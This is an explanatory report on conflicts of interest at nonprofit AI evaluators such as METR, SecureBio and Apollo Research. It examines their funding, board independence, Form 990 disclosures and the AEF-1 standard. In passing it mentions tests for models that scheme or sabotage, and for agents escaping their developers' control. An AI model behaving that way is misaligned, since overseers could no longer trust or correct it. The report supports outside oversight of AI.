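# Conflict-of-interest policies and independent boards at nonprofit AI evaluators: what disclosure rules can and cannot show

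## What nonprofit AI evaluators do and how their conflicts of interest arise

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews the company's claims about their safety. "AI companies" here means the developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most evaluators are small nonprofits that work by invitation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law requires AI companies to allow outside evaluation; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. An evaluator therefore needs the goodwill of the company it is judging. It may also hire that company's former staff, and some evaluators take the company's money. Conflict-of-interest policies, independent boards and disclosures are meant to give readers a reason to trust the findings despite these ties.

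Few people outside the field worried about evaluators' conflicts of interest until autumn 2026. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, giving them employee-like access for an extended time. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and President Trump both backed the idea. Nobody had settled who would pay these evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

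### The evaluators and their legal forms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the nonprofit evaluator mentioned most often, and its independence came into public dispute in 2026. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to TIME.

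SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology, including whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds automated tools for monitoring agents, testing their behaviour and interpreting their inner workings. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and measures what new models can do; its *Making sense of AI* also lists model evaluations as a service for clients. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, does safety research and looks for ways around the safeguards companies build into their models.

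The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank and a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law. It wants outside auditing of AI companies to become universal. Its co-founder Miles Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits but does not aim to be the auditor itself.

Apollo Research should no longer be listed as a nonprofit, though it often is. It tests models for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. It used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). This is a for-profit company that has to consider both its shareholders and its mission, as OpenAI (2025) put it when planning the same change for its own commercial arm. Other evaluators were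 commercial from the start, including the startup Vals AI and the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff Anthropic chose for its first embedded team.

### What they produce, and why outsiders cannot repeat it

In an evaluation, researchers put questions or scenarios to a model and analyse what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, such as skill at hacking, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, describes the main techniques. Testers can ask a model large sets of questions and score the answers automatically. They can give an agent a practical task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system. Domain experts can try to get round the model's safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary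 tools such as internet search.

Evaluators use judgement to decide which tasks to set, how thoroughly to test the model and what score should cause alarm. A tester who stops slightly too early will make the model look safer than it is, and readers of the report probably won't be able to tell.

Reviewing a safety report takes even more judgement, because the reviewer is assessing an argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found the argument weak. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the counting of one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone.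 It eventually agreed, partly because its own tests had since supported the conclusion.

An outsider who doubts such a review cannot redo it, because METR worked partly from material that Anthropic had not published. For a separate review of Anthropic's report on the same model's sabotage risk, METR read the unredacted text and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR keeps such material under confidentiality rules that it has outlined publicly (METR, 2026).

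Tests of unreleased models are also hard to check. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, which the public never gets, and it keeps some of its test questions private so that no company can train on them. Evaluators may also have little time. Several have adopted AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations written by members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to five for OpenAI's Astra model and, NPR reported, got four. By the time anyone else can use the model, the version that SecureBio tested may no longer be available. Because readers cannot check the work directly, they have to decide whether to trust the evaluator.

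### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a circumstance that creates a risk of a secondary interest improperly influencing a professional judgement. This definition comes from medicine, where the US Institute of Medicine adopted a very similar one in 2009. An evaluator's primary interest is getting the answer right. Its secondary interests are whatever else it stands to gain or lose, such as a fee or an invitation to test the next model. Most secondary interests, including wanting to be paid, are legitimate.

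The definition is about risk, which is distinct from the tie that creates it and from any bias that results. METR has a tie to AI companies because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. These benefits create a risk because, as METR itself has disclosed, they encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A finding would be biased if it differed from the one METR would have reached without the benefits.

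Nobody can observe that difference in a single case, because nobody has the report that a METR without ties would have written. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic but called its evidence inadequate. Readers could cite the agreement as a sign of bias or the criticism as a sign of independence, but neither settles the question. Across many cases, the effect can show up statistically. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which incentives of this sort tilted findings towards what management wanted. AI evaluation is probably too young, and its reports too varied, for anyone to run the same study.

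Policies often divide conflicts into actual, potential and perceived. A conflict is actual when the secondary interest bears on a judgement someone is making now. An employee who owns OpenAI shares while scoring an OpenAI model has an actual conflict, even if the scoring is impeccable. If the same employee is working on something unrelated but could join the OpenAI project next month, the conflict is potential. A perceived conflict is a tie that a reasonable outsider would think could sway a judgement, whether or not it does. Perception matters a good deal to evaluators because their value depends mostly on their credibility. UK AISI listed the removal of "real or perceived conflicts or biases" as one of the benefits of third-party testing.

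Conflicts can also belong to a person or to an institution. The employee with OpenAI shares has an individual conflict. SecureBio has had an institutional one, because its Detection team, which works on early warning of new pathogens, took a grant from the OpenAI Foundation while its AI team was evaluating OpenAI's models. SecureBio answered that the two teams have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, and that the grant would not influence what it says about any company's models. This separation protects the testers from direct pressure over the grant, but it gives less protection to anyone who oversees both teams and has to care about both budgets.

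### Where the conflicts come from

Money is an obvious source of conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and that ignored signs of fraud. AI evaluators differ widely in the payments they accept. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. Donations can also create a conflict if the donor works for a company under evaluation. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, while AVERI has accepted them from several non-executive employees and says that no single donor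 supplies most of its funding.

Shares in an AI company can create a conflict of interest that lasts after an employee leaves. Evaluators need technical staff, some of whom come from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that such people usually cannot sell their equity until some time has passed. A new recruit may therefore be testing a product whose success would raise the value of their shares. Evaluators can hold shares too. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which it defends as a kind of hedge because the investments would pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible way to manage an endowment, but it gives Epoch AI a financial stake in the industry it measures.

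Personal relationships are harder to see from outside. An evaluator whose spouse works at Anthropic has a reason to care how Anthropic fares, regardless of their own finances. Disclosure rules can cover a broad range of relationships. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, required staff who investigated grants to disclose close friends and professional mentors, as well as family and romantic partners, whenever these relationships overlapped with their grants.

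Career conflicts come mostly from jobs an assessor might want later. An assessor who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason not to annoy it, much as a regulator might go easy on a possible future employer. It is harder to tell how a past job might bias an assessor. Barnes told TIME of having been one of the most openly critical employees at OpenAI, so a reader who assumes that former staff are loyal could get the direction of any bias backwards.

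Access is the one tie to AI companies that no evaluator of unreleased models can avoid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A company doesn't need to threaten an evaluator, because it can invite someone else next time. Apollo Research has argued that meaningful testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model miss what went wrong earlier in development. That seems right, but it may make the problem worse, since an evaluator with that much access has more to lose if the company withdraws it.

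Some critics would also count a shared outlook as a conflict of interest. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and some of its donors also fund its peers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both METR and Epoch AI, and Geoff Ralston has given to both METR and AVERI. The critics' argument is that people who have built careers around a danger have a stake in the danger being real, and that they may also be too lenient with a company whose staff share their worries. The first bias would lead evaluators to overstate risks and the second to understate them, which makes the charge hard to test, though it could still be true.

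One argument against treating opinions about AI's dangers as conflicts of interest is that every competent evaluator has one, including those who think the danger is overblown. Such an opinion concerns the very question under study, so it is odd to call it a secondary interest. A rule against these opinions would also be unenforceable, because people cannot sell a belief as they can sell shares, and an organisation that excluded everyone who held one would have no staff. Epoch AI declares itself neutral on whether AI progress is good and reports that its employees are split, which may balance the organisation but does not change any employee's opinions.

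The objection seems right that an outlook alone is not a conflict of interest, but the worry that it could cause bias is reasonable. The remedy is to bring in reviewers who disagree. When the outlook comes with a grant or a close friendship, that tie is an ordinary conflict of interest.

### Four responses to a conflict

An organisation can prohibit a tie outright. METR bans gifts from AI company employees, and SecureBio and Apollo Research refuse contingent payment, meaning payment that depends on what the evaluation finds. A prohibition works well on the thing it names, but a ban on contingent payment covers one contract at a time, and the next contract may still depend on how favourable the last report was. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

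Divestment means selling or giving up the financial interest. It removes the hope of profit but not old friendships and loyalties. It also depends on the owner being able to sell, and someone with locked-up equity in an AI company may not be able to.

Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of a particular piece of work. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Newsrooms also use recusal. The *Editorial standards and ethics* of Transformer, an AI news publication, bars reporters from directly covering an AI company that employs their spouse. Recusal does not remove the person's tie to the company or any influence they have over colleagues. It is also hard for a small group with few specialists. It is nearly useless for an institutional conflict, because the evaluator would have to turn down the work.

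Disclosure means telling readers or a board about the tie without removing it. Readers learn that they should perhaps discount the finding, but they have to work out for themselves by how much. Disclosure is often the only option left when the conflict comes from dependence on access. An evaluator cannot prohibit or divest the access it needs to do its job, and recusing everyone who benefits from that access would leave no one to do the work.

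### What nonprofit status changes

A nonprofit has no owners and must keep any surplus in the organisation. METR, for example, has no shareholders who would gain if it pleased an AI company. Epoch AI charges its clients at least as much as industry consultants would and puts any profit back into its work, mainly its public research.

Apollo Research has now raised a first round of funding from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y. It is also building software to monitor AI agents and is prioritizing customers at the frontier of developing or using them. Those customers could well include companies whose models it evaluates. To protect its purpose, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" independent of the company and its funders, and gave the seat to Kokotajlo.

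Charities face most of the other pressures too. Their staff may own shares in AI companies, have friends there or want better-paid jobs there. Many charities charge AI companies fees. Even a charity that refuses such fees and raises plenty of money elsewhere still depends on AI companies. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still cannot test an unreleased model unless the company that built it agrees.

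## What US nonprofit law requires and what tax filings reveal

METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Their directors owe them certain legal duties, and each organisation must file a public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. Both the duties and the form deal with conflicts of interest, but lawmakers were mainly trying to stop insiders from enriching themselves at a charity's expense. The rules do little to help someone reading a safety evaluation.

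### Directors' duties and the IRS sample policy

State law gives the directors of a nonprofit corporation a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to stay informed and decide as prudently as a sensible person would in the same position. A director who approves a budget without reading it may breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the charity's interests ahead of their own, so a director may not steer a contract to a spouse's company at an inflated price.

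A conflict-of-interest policy sets out a procedure for meeting the duty of loyalty. The usual model is the IRS's *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023), which covers directors, principal officers and members of committees that exercise the board's powers. They have a "financial interest" if they own part of, or are paid by, an organisation that has, or is negotiating, a transaction or arrangement with the charity. Interests held through family or investments also count.

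Suppose a director of an evaluator owns shares in a cloud company that wants to sell the evaluator computing time. The director must tell the board about the shares and any other material facts, then leave the room while the others decide whether there is a conflict. They may decide there isn't one. According to an IRS training text, a financial interest is not necessarily a conflict, and the board has to judge from the circumstances.

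If the board finds a conflict, the director may argue for the deal but must leave before the discussion and vote. The chair can appoint someone disinterested to look for alternatives, such as another cloud company. If the board cannot reasonably get a better deal from a supplier that poses no conflict, the disinterested directors vote on whether the original deal is fair and in the charity's best interest. The minutes record who disclosed what, who was present, which alternatives the board considered and how the vote went.

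Everyone under the policy also signs a statement each year confirming that they have read the policy, understand it and agree to comply. The statement does not have to list their investments.

This works well for buying computing time but poorly for evaluations. Suppose instead that the director owns shares in Anthropic, and the evaluator wants access to an unreleased Claude model. The access agreement probably counts as an "arrangement", so the director should disclose the shares and leave the room. But the remaining directors cannot get that model from another supplier. The policy only requires them to decide whether the agreement is good for the charity, not to consider whether the shares could affect the report.

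The policy also doesn't cover most of the people who would write the report. The template in ASAE's *Basic Form 990 Governance Policies and Procedures* (2024) similarly covers only directors, officers and the top executive and finance staff. Both templates deal with financial interests, but the Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* points out that personal and political involvements can also divide loyalties.

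Federal tax law does not require a charity to have a conflict-of-interest policy. According to UT Law CLE, a legal training text, applicants for charitable status must state on Form 1023 whether they have adopted a policy consistent with the IRS's sample. In its *Form 1023* guidance, the IRS encourages them to adopt one as protection against charges of impropriety, but a charity can answer no. Some states go further. New York, for example, requires a policy by statute, according to a Holdings guide for nonprofits.

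### Limits on paying insiders

Section 4958 of the tax code penalises "excess benefit transactions", in which a charity gives an insider more than it gets back. Insiders are people who had substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, along with their relatives and the companies they control. If an evaluator pays a director $100,000 for software worth $60,000, the excess is $40,000. The director must repay the excess and also owes a tax of 25% of it, or $10,000. A director who doesn't repay it in time owes a further 200%, or $80,000. Board members who knowingly approved the deal can owe tax as well.

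A board can largely protect itself if its disinterested members approve the payment in advance, using data on comparable deals, and record their reasons. FAR.AI's return for 2024, which the data service Siviq reproduces, describes a process close to this, in which the board set the chief executive's pay by comparing it with that of managers at similar organisations.

Under section 5227 of California's Corporations Code, no more than 49% of a public charity's directors may be people the charity has paid in the past year for work other than serving on the board, or close relatives of such people. FAR.AI is a California corporation with three voting directors, so it can have only one such director. SecureBio is incorporated in Delaware, which has no comparable limit. It is less clear whether California's limit applies to METR. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* gives a California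 address, but the limit depends on the state of incorporation, which ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax return, does not include.

Neither rule would apply if a director persuaded an evaluator to soften its report on a company whose shares the director owned, because any profit would come from the stock market rather than from the evaluator.

Such a director would probably still breach the duty of loyalty, since an evaluator exists to produce accurate findings. But mostly only the state attorney general and the other directors can enforce that duty, and a member of the public who relied on the report usually cannot sue. An attorney general would also have to show that the director's shares had changed the finding, which is very hard to do in a single case.

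### What charities report on Form 990

Charities report the number of voting members of their board on line 1a of Part VI, the governance section of the form, and the number who are independent on line 1b. According to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* guidance, they must use the form's own definition of independence, even if state law or their internal policy has a different one. Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025) explains the test, which has four parts:

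- Neither the charity nor a related organisation paid the director as an officer or employee. (A related organisation is, roughly, one that controls the charity, or that the charity controls, or that has the same controller.)
- They did not pay the director more than $10,000 in total as an independent contractor. Expenses and reasonable fees for serving on the board do not count.
- Neither the director nor a family member was involved in a transaction that the charity has to report on Schedule L, the part of the return for dealings with insiders.
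- Neither was involved in a similar transaction with a related organisation.

All four parts concern dealings with the charity or its affiliates. A director with ordinary shareholdings in every company the charity evaluates would pass. So would the charity's largest donor, because the form's instructions allow independent directors to give any amount. A director can even have a conflict over a particular deal and still count as independent. The law firm Reinhart's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the Independent Governing Board* gives the example of someone who receives a small consulting fee at the market rate. The label is also a poor measure of distance from the AI industry. OpenAI's own nonprofit counted eight of its nine voting members as independent on its 2024 return.

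On line 2, charities state whether any officer, director or key employee has a family or business relationship with another. A key employee is, roughly, a highly paid employee who has powers like an officer's or controls a large part of the organisation. The question covers only ties between insiders of the same charity. For example, Adam Gleave is listed as an unpaid director on METR's 2024 return and as the paid chief executive on FAR.AI's. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI charges for services it provides to organisations that build or shape frontier models. METR's return has no line for reporting a director's tie of this kind.

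A charity need only make a "reasonable effort" to find out about its insiders' ties, and it can do so by sending them a questionnaire, such as the one in Public Counsel's *Sample Independent Governing Body Policy* (2026). The charity's tax-filing answers about these ties therefore depend on what insiders know and choose to report.

Charities state on lines 12a to 12c whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether officers, directors and key employees must disclose their interests every year, and whether the charity regularly monitors and enforces compliance. On line 19 they explain whether and how they make the policy public. SecureBio answered yes to the questions on line 12 in its 2022 return, which Siviq also reproduces. It gave the generic explanation that directors, officers and key employees agree to follow the policy when they join and disclose any conflicts, "which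 are then handled in accordance with the policy".

Schedule L covers excess benefits, loans, grants and business deals involving insiders, including founders and large donors as well as officers, directors and key employees. Some transactions have to be reported only above a minimum amount. For example, a charity generally has to report a salary paid to a director's relative only if it is more than $10,000. ProPublica labels these reported dealings "conflict of interest transactions" on the charity's page. The label is a little misleading, because the board may have handled the deal impeccably, and a charity without the label may still have many conflicts that Schedule L doesn't cover.

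Part VII of the form lists the pay of officers, directors, key employees and up to five other highly paid staff. Charities must also state whether an unrelated organisation paid anyone on the list for work done for the charity. This could help reveal whether an AI company pays the salary of an evaluator's chief executive. FAR.AI answered no for 2024, as did SecureBio for 2022.

### A researcher who owns shares

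Suppose a researcher at an evaluator owns $200,000 of shares in an AI company and tests that company's models. The researcher is not an officer, director or key employee of the evaluator. This conflict is arguably worse than a director's, because the researcher chooses the tasks and interprets the scores. The table lists the parts of the evaluator's tax return where a reader might look for this conflict.

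| Part of the return | What the charity reports | Would the shares appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Part VI, line 1b | Number of independent directors | No. The researcher is not on the board. |
| Part VI, line 2 | Ties among officers, directors and key employees | No. The researcher is in none of these groups. |
| Part VI, lines 12a–12c | Whether a conflict policy exists and how the charity enforces it | No. The answers concern the policy, not anyone's holdings. |
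| Part VII | Pay of insiders and some highly paid staff | No. The researcher's salary may appear, but investments do not. |
| Schedule L | The charity's dealings with insiders | No. The charity has no such dealing to report. |
| Balance sheet | The charity's own assets | No. The shares belong to the researcher. |
| Schedule O | Written explanations | Only if the charity volunteers the information. |

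If the researcher became an unpaid director, a typical policy would require them to tell the board about the shares, but the public return would still not show the holding. The return would not show it even if the AI company paid the evaluator a fee. Schedule L covers deals with a company that insiders control, but the *Glossary* to the form sets the threshold at more than 35% of the voting power, and hardly anyone owns that much of a leading AI company.

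The form also reveals little about the shares a charity owns. A charity that invests in AI stocks, as Epoch AI does, reports the total value of its publicly traded securities without naming the companies.

### Donor secrecy and late filings

Public charities give the IRS the names of their large donors on Schedule B, but the public copy leaves the names out. In the public data for SecureBio's 2022 return, the fields for the donor's name, address and contribution all read "RESTRICTED".

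Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, must disclose more than public charities. Their return, the IRS's *Form 990-PF* (2025), is open to the public and lists their grant recipients, large donors and stock holdings. Public charities also name the organisations that receive their large grants. Readers can therefore work out some of an evaluator's funding from its funders' returns.

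Grantable's *Securebio Inc* traces $4.6 million in grants to SecureBio in 2023 and 2024 this way. The largest funder was Good Ventures, a foundation that gave $1.9 million. SecureBio reported about $11.1 million in contributions over those two years, according to Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, so the grants account for roughly two-fifths of the total. (The match is imperfect because givers and recipients may use different financial years.)

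Even a traced grant may not reveal who chose to give the money. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $15.4 million in grants to FAR.AI for 2025, of which $14.4 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust manages donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose holders recommend grants for a sponsoring charity to make. The sponsor's tax return names the recipient but not the account holder, so an AI company's founder could support any evaluator through such a fund without the public finding out. METR voluntarily names many of its supporters. It also bans gifts from AI company employees, including gifts made at their direction, which should cover these funds, but only METR can check that nobody has broken the rule.

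All this information arrives late. A return is due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and charities can get six more months automatically. According to Cause IQ, the IRS received SecureBio's 2022 return in November 2023, and two returns for 2023 in October and November 2024. A payment made in January could stay out of public view for 22 months, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. METR's return for 2026, a year of heavy fundraising, may not be due until November 2027.

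### What the evaluators' 2024 returns contain

The table gives the main figures from three evaluators' returns for 2024. METR's return for that year is the latest that ProPublica lists.

| | METR | FAR.AI | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $13.64 million | $24.29 million | $7.32 million |
| Contributions | $13.60 million | $23.25 million | $6.82 million |
| Payments for services | $0 | $429,091 | $326,249 |
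| Expenses | $8.23 million | $8.60 million | $4.25 million |

The most informative figure in METR's tax return is its zero revenue from services. An AI company's fee for an evaluation should appear there, so the return supports METR's statement that it does not accept such fees. The return does not rule out a donation from an AI company, which would be included in the $13.6 million of contributions.

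The zero also does not reflect the free computing credits that METR receives from AI companies. Charities leave donated services and the free use of facilities out of their revenue on Form 990. SecureBio, for example, received $204,487 of such help in 2022, and the amount appears only in a schedule reconciling the return with its audited accounts. METR would probably treat its credits the same way, so readers could not tell from its revenue whether the credits are worth a great deal.

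FAR.AI's $429,091 appears under "earned revenue", with no payers named. Some of it may have come from AI companies, and some may be rent, since FAR.AI also runs a shared office in Berkeley. SecureBio's income from services rose from $18,529 in 2023 to $326,249 in 2024. More paid testing for AI companies could explain the increase, but the figures alone cannot confirm it.

The returns are much more precise about pay. METR paid Beth Barnes $172,737 in 2024, and a related organisation paid Barnes another $75,637. Five other people on METR's list also received pay from a related organisation, most likely the Alignment Research Center, from which METR had just separated. The list doesn't show whether any of them owned shares in an AI company.

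Two of the three voting members of FAR.AI's board counted as independent in 2024. FAR.AI reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy with annual disclosure and that there were no family or business ties among its insiders. SecureBio counted all three of its voting members as independent in 2022. ProPublica's summary does not give the number of independent members on METR's board.

The balance sheets may be a better guide to independence than the governance answers, because an evaluator with reserves can more easily withstand losing a client or donor. METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, or about eight months of spending at that year's rate. FAR.AI had $22.5 million, enough for more than two and a half years, although donors had restricted the use of $14.8 million of it.

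## The evaluators' own conflict policies, clause by clause

Charity law and Form 990 largely don't cover an evaluator's ties to the companies it tests, so the evaluators have written their own voluntary rules. NPR found that evaluators have no uniform set of rules, so each organisation decides which ties to ban, manage or only disclose. The evaluators disagree most openly about whether to take money from AI companies.

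### AEF-1, the shared standard

The closest thing the evaluators have to a common text is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum published it as a standard and checklist on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio co-developed the standard, METR contributed to it and AVERI staff helped write it. The evaluators therefore wrote the standard that readers now use to judge them. Few others had the knowledge to write it, but they had a reason to leave out any requirement they could not meet. Brundage calls AEF-1 a great start but an early "bronze standard", and wants a more demanding one for full audits.

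SecureBio has published an account of how it applies AEF-1. On conflicts of interest, it discloses its funding, refuses contingent payment and lets no AI developer exercise "organizational or financial control" over its research or assessments. Control is a high threshold, because a company that supplied 30% of an evaluator's income would have plenty of influence without having control.

Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard has many gaps, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) illustrates them with a hypothetical evaluator called Andy. Andy founds an AI company with his sister, and they ask their father to invest. Andy then gives his sister his shares, leaves and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. He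 also worries that a harsh report would lose him future invitations.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 fails to deal with these ties. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, and it is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that it is owned by a competitor of the tested company, but does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Such control could bias a report in the opposite direction, towards finding fault.

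Better drafting could close most of these gaps. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, already goes further in places. Its signatories want no frontier AI company, including competitors of the company being evaluated, to own or govern an embedded evaluator. They would also rule out "other significant commercial business" between the evaluator and the company it evaluates, and any payment "or other reward" that depends on the findings. The letter is not binding and covers only embedded evaluators.

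However it is worded, a conflict policy cannot stop evaluators from hoping that a company will invite them back. Future access is in principle a "reward", but the company never has to promise it, so there is no agreement for a rule to forbid.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that excluding everyone with past connections to an AI company would be impractical and undesirable because so few people have the relevant expertise, and that this makes proportionate disclosure especially important. The shortage of experts is a good reason not to ban former employees, but not to ignore a pending job offer, because requiring evaluators to declare offers would exclude hardly anyone.

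### What each evaluator publishes

The table compares the rules that five evaluators set out on their main public pages. Apollo Research's page, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), gives "some details" of an internal policy. METR's and SecureBio's pages each link to a fuller conflict policy. AVERI's column comes from Brundage's announcement of its launch. "Not stated" therefore means that the public page has no such rule, though the organisation may have one elsewhere.

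| | METR | SecureBio | Apollo Research | Epoch AI | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Company assessments; people not stated | Every model assessment; people not stated | Any individual with a financial interest | The organisation; staff not stated | Not stated |
| Payment by AI companies | None accepted | Costs, in some engagements; never contingent | Generally a fair market price; never contingent | Accepted; aims for at least consultants' rates | Not stated |
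| Donations from AI company staff | Refused | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Accepted from non-executives |
| Free model use | Accepted for evaluations, research and engineering | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Five companies have offered credits |
| Shares | Not stated | Not stated | Holder steps aside | Organisation owns AI and chip stocks; staff holdings not stated | Not stated |
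| Family ties | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Recusal | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for a financial interest | Not stated | Not stated |
| Disclosure in reports | Conflicts it has not mitigated | Funding or its absence, and other relevant conflicts | Not stated | Industry sponsorship and data access agreements | Not stated |
| Enforcement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

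Two rows of the table are empty because, on these pages, no evaluator listed gives a rule on family ties or explains what would happen to someone who broke a rule.

The strength of the wording also varies. SecureBio says it "never" accepts contingent funding, so a single contract with contingent terms would prove it wrong. Apollo Research says it "generally" asks for a market price, which leaves room for exceptions. Epoch AI mostly lists questions it asks itself before taking on a partner, such as whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, but it does not promise to turn down a project if the answer is no.

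### Should AI companies pay evaluators?

METR refuses payment because, it says, independent funding has let it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Apollo Research thinks evaluators deserve fair pay and wants evaluation to grow into something like a larger, established industry. SecureBio takes a middle position, charging its costs in some engagements and disclosing whether it did.

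One argument for charging is that free work subsidises rich companies. FAR.AI gives this reason in *We are committed to transparency*, and Epoch AI gives it too. If an evaluator spends $300,000 of its donors' money testing a model, the company gets information it might otherwise have had to buy. Donors may think the money well spent if the public gets a frank report. The argument is much stronger for private work. FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models, and donors have little reason to pay for results they will never see.

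Charging fees also helps an evaluator hire. In *FYI*, a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR explained that it had to compete with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limited its recruiting. This is a drawback of refusing fees, though METR's fundraising in 2026 has probably reduced it. Evaluators whose work is less well known may not be able to raise as much.

The main argument against charging for evaluations is that it makes evaluators depend on the companies they assess, and a ban on contingent payment does not remove that dependence. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many assessors are small and vulnerable to pressure from the companies that pay them. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $300,000 per model and releases four models a year. If a harsh report lowers the evaluator's chance of keeping that work next year from 90% to 60%, its expected loss in revenue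 is 30% of $1.2 million, or $360,000.

An unpaid evaluator facing the same drop loses no fees and can still pay its staff next month, though it may lose access and, with it, some of its appeal to donors.

Apollo Research tries to limit conflicts of interest by refusing "miscellaneous grants or investments" from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Distinguishing grants from fees makes sense because a contract specifies the work and its price, whereas a grant may not be for any particular work, which makes it harder to tell generosity from influence.

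The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio's Detection team shows how much the policies differ. Apollo Research would probably have had to refuse it, if Apollo counts the foundation and the company as one organisation. FAR.AI would have counted the money towards its limit on income from AI developers if the foundation was acting on OpenAI's behalf. SecureBio took the grant and defended it in public.

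Apollo's rule dates from November 2025, before Apollo became a for-profit company. The rule would not apply if an AI company bought Apollo's software for monitoring agents, a growing part of its business, because the payment would be neither a grant nor an investment. The sale could still breach the Forum's condition against other significant commercial business, depending on what "significant" means.

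A "fair market price" is also hard to verify, because there are few buyers and sellers and evaluators rarely publish what they charge. Epoch AI gives the amounts of most of its listed donations but not the value of its contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. An AI company could overpay a friendly evaluator, and both could call the price fair. Charging only for costs, as SecureBio does, leaves less room for overpayment, but the evaluator still depends on the payments because the costs include salaries.

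FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total. This is one of the few rules that an outsider can partly test. In 2024, FAR.AI's income from services was 1.8% of its revenue, so fees from AI companies could not have exceeded the limit. But the limit applies to the whole organisation, so AI companies could pay for all the work of a small testing team, including the reports it writes, without reaching 10%.

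Apollo's comparison with established industries only partly supports its case. Clients also pay US financial auditors, but Securities and Exchange Commission rules define the financial, employment and business relationships that impair an auditor's independence. AI evaluators have no equivalent regulator. Apollo itself presents client payment as a temporary arrangement until the field reaches a state where "other mechanisms may be promising".

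*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends one such mechanism, in which regulators make companies fund evaluations without letting them pick the evaluator or influence the result. The real problem seems to be that a company can go elsewhere. That is why the evaluator in the $360,000 example is afraid, and the fee adds to what it would lose. If someone else assigned evaluators, Apollo's fees would be fairly harmless.

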